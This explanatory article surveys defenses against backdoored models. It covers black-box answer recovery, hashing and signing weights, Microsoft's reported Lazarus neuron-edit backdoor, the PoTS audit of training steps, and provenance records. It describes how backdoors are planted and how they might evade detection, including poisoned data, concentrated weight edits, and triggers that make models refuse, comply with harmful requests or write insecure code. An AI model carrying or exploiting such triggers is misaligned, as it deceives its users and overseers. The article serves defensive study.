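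The same approach works on a backdoored model if the right answers follow a simple enough rule. If the true relationship $f$ between inputs and answers is linear and has no constant term, then

$$f(x^*)=f(x^*+a)-f(a)$$

for any $a$, so a defender can work out the answer for a suspicious input $x^*$ from the answers for two other inputs. The hard part is to choose random inputs that are related in the right way but that each look like an ordinary input. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs will then usually answer them correctly, and an attacker who chose $x^*$ can't predict which questions the defender will ask.

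This differs from adding noise to $x^*$ and taking a vote, which fails if an attacker has corrupted the model's answers for all inputs close to $x^*$, including the noisy copies. An attacker can do that without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy, but corrupting its answers across the whole range of ordinary inputs would make it visibly inaccurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for several kinds of relationship:

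| True relationship between inputs and answers | What the defender gets |
|---|---|
| Close to a "Fourier-heavy" yes-or-no function, which includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few of the inputs | A whole clean model |
| Close to a linear function | A clean answer for each input of interest |
| Close to a polynomial | A clean answer for each input of interest |

These methods guarantee a result that has good accuracy and is essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. For whole models, "essentially the same" means that the possible results have almost the same probabilities in both cases. For linear and polynomial relationships, it means that the answers differ only slightly. The defender needs only black-box access to the model and doesn't have to trust the supplier, but must know that the true relationship has the required form. Goldwasser, Shafer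 and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution of data.

A bank might have reason to think that a simple formula predicts loan defaults fairly well, but nobody knows of a comparable rule for photographs of traffic signs or for good answers to a prompt. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. The methods people now use on real models lack this guarantee, and Reese and colleagues concluded from the TrojAI programme that these methods can leave part of a backdoor in place.

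### Comparing a model with the original

A buyer who has a trusted copy of the original weights can check directly whether somebody has tampered with a model. Microsoft recommended this check in November 2026, when its researchers described Lazarus, a way to plant a backdoor in a language model by altering a few rarely active neurons.

Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He says advanced AI agents can spot unusual edits to the weights if asked to look, but reliable detection requires a comparison with the original. Microsoft had not seen attackers using the technique.

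The simplest way to compare two files is by their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints calculated from each file. If the hashes match, the buyer can be practically certain that the files are identical. A developer can also sign the weights, which lets a buyer check that a file came from that developer and that nobody has changed it since. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, says that Microsoft is working on such signatures, along with checks on the origin of models in Foundry, its AI model platform.

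An exact match is impossible if a supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the model. Microsoft still advises companies to compare each new version with its declared base model. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few. Comparing the weights should therefore help against direct edits, but it has the same weakness as a detector, because the buyer is looking for a side effect. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples also makes small changes to many weights, and an attacker who edits the weights directly might be able to disguise the edits by spreading them out.

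Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, makes a similar criticism of Microsoft's suggestion that AI agents audit other models. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who designed a backdoor to evade them. Both objections are fair. A buyer needs those rates to judge what it means when an agent finds no backdoor. Microsoft says that model repositories should tell users that passing an audit "does not guarantee safe behavior".

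Even an exact match shows only that the buyer has the same weights as the original. If the developer trained on 250 poisoned documents from the web, the original and every genuine copy contain the backdoor. An insider could also have edited the weights before the developer signed them.

A proof of who trained a model doesn't show that the model is free of planted behaviour either. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their undetectable backdoor could itself serve as such a proof. The trainer would publish the secret change to an input, which barely affects the output, and anyone could confirm with two queries that it works. Nobody else could have found the change efficiently, so it identifies the trainer.

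### Checking the training run

To learn whether the original is sound, the buyer needs evidence about how somebody made it. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, propose that an auditor check the training while it is happening. After each step, the developer hands over the new weights and the recipe for the step, including the batch of training data, the settings and the random seed. The auditor starts from the same earlier weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last layers. The step passes if

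$$\lVert W_{\text{auditor}}-W_{\text{developer}}\rVert_2<\epsilon ,$$

where the left-hand side measures the distance between the two sets of updated weights in those layers, and $\epsilon$ allows for the small differences that occur between honest runs. If the developer trained on poisoned data but declared a clean batch, the weights should differ by more.

Seddik and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was either to refuse harmless requests or to comply with harmful ones. After a single training step with a quarter of the batch poisoned, the models refused 69% to 88% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. They also refused about 15% to 46% of harmless requests without it, so these backdoors were not very stealthy.

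On most of the models, checking only the final layer detected poisoning when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. On the Llama model, the poisoning became clear only when it made up half the batch, although a quarter was enough to make that model refuse 88% of triggered requests. Checking a few more layers improved detection. The method also detected when the developer secretly ran up to three extra training steps on poisoned data.

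The check was up to three times faster than the training step, so an auditor who checked every step would still need at least a third of the developer's training time. Seddik and colleagues call their method a heuristic and say the auditor and developer must use identical hardware. They haven't tested it on larger models or on pretraining, where the poisoned share could be far below 10%, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

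If the check works, the buyer learns that the developer followed the declared recipe, which helps against an employee who secretly swaps the training data. But a developer who has unknowingly collected poisoned web pages will declare them truthfully and pass every step. A developer who tampered with the random numbers used to set the starting weights would also pass, because the auditor starts from the same weights. To prevent this, the auditor would have to supply the random numbers.

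### What a complete record would cover

Kaneko lists six ways in which information about a secret trigger rule can reach a model. The list is a good guide to what a record of a model's origin has to include:

| Route for the trigger rule | What the record has to show |
|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned training examples | Who supplied each example and its label |
| Training inputs designed around the rule | Who wrote or selected the inputs |
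| Random numbers used in training | Who generated them, and how |
| Direct changes to the weights | Hashes of the weights at every stage, and who had access |
| A secret in the input when the model runs | The prompts, memory and settings that the system supplies |
| An outside service that the model consults | The system's network connections |

The record would also have to cover the architecture and the compiler, because attackers can put backdoors there too. A developer with good security could realistically provide most of these entries, but not a full account of the data. They can record which website every document came from, but can't establish who wrote it or why. So even a detailed record may rule out tampering by insiders and suppliers but not a backdoor that a stranger planted through the web.

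Since some doubt will remain, Microsoft also recommends limiting what a triggered agent could do. According to Help Net Security, it advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their network traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. These limits apply whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the buyer doesn't have to detect one. For example, if an agent has no way to reach the backup files, no trigger can make it delete them, as long as the restrictions hold. But the restrictions don't help when the planted behaviour is something the agent has permission to do, such as when a coding agent writes insecure code in response to a trigger.
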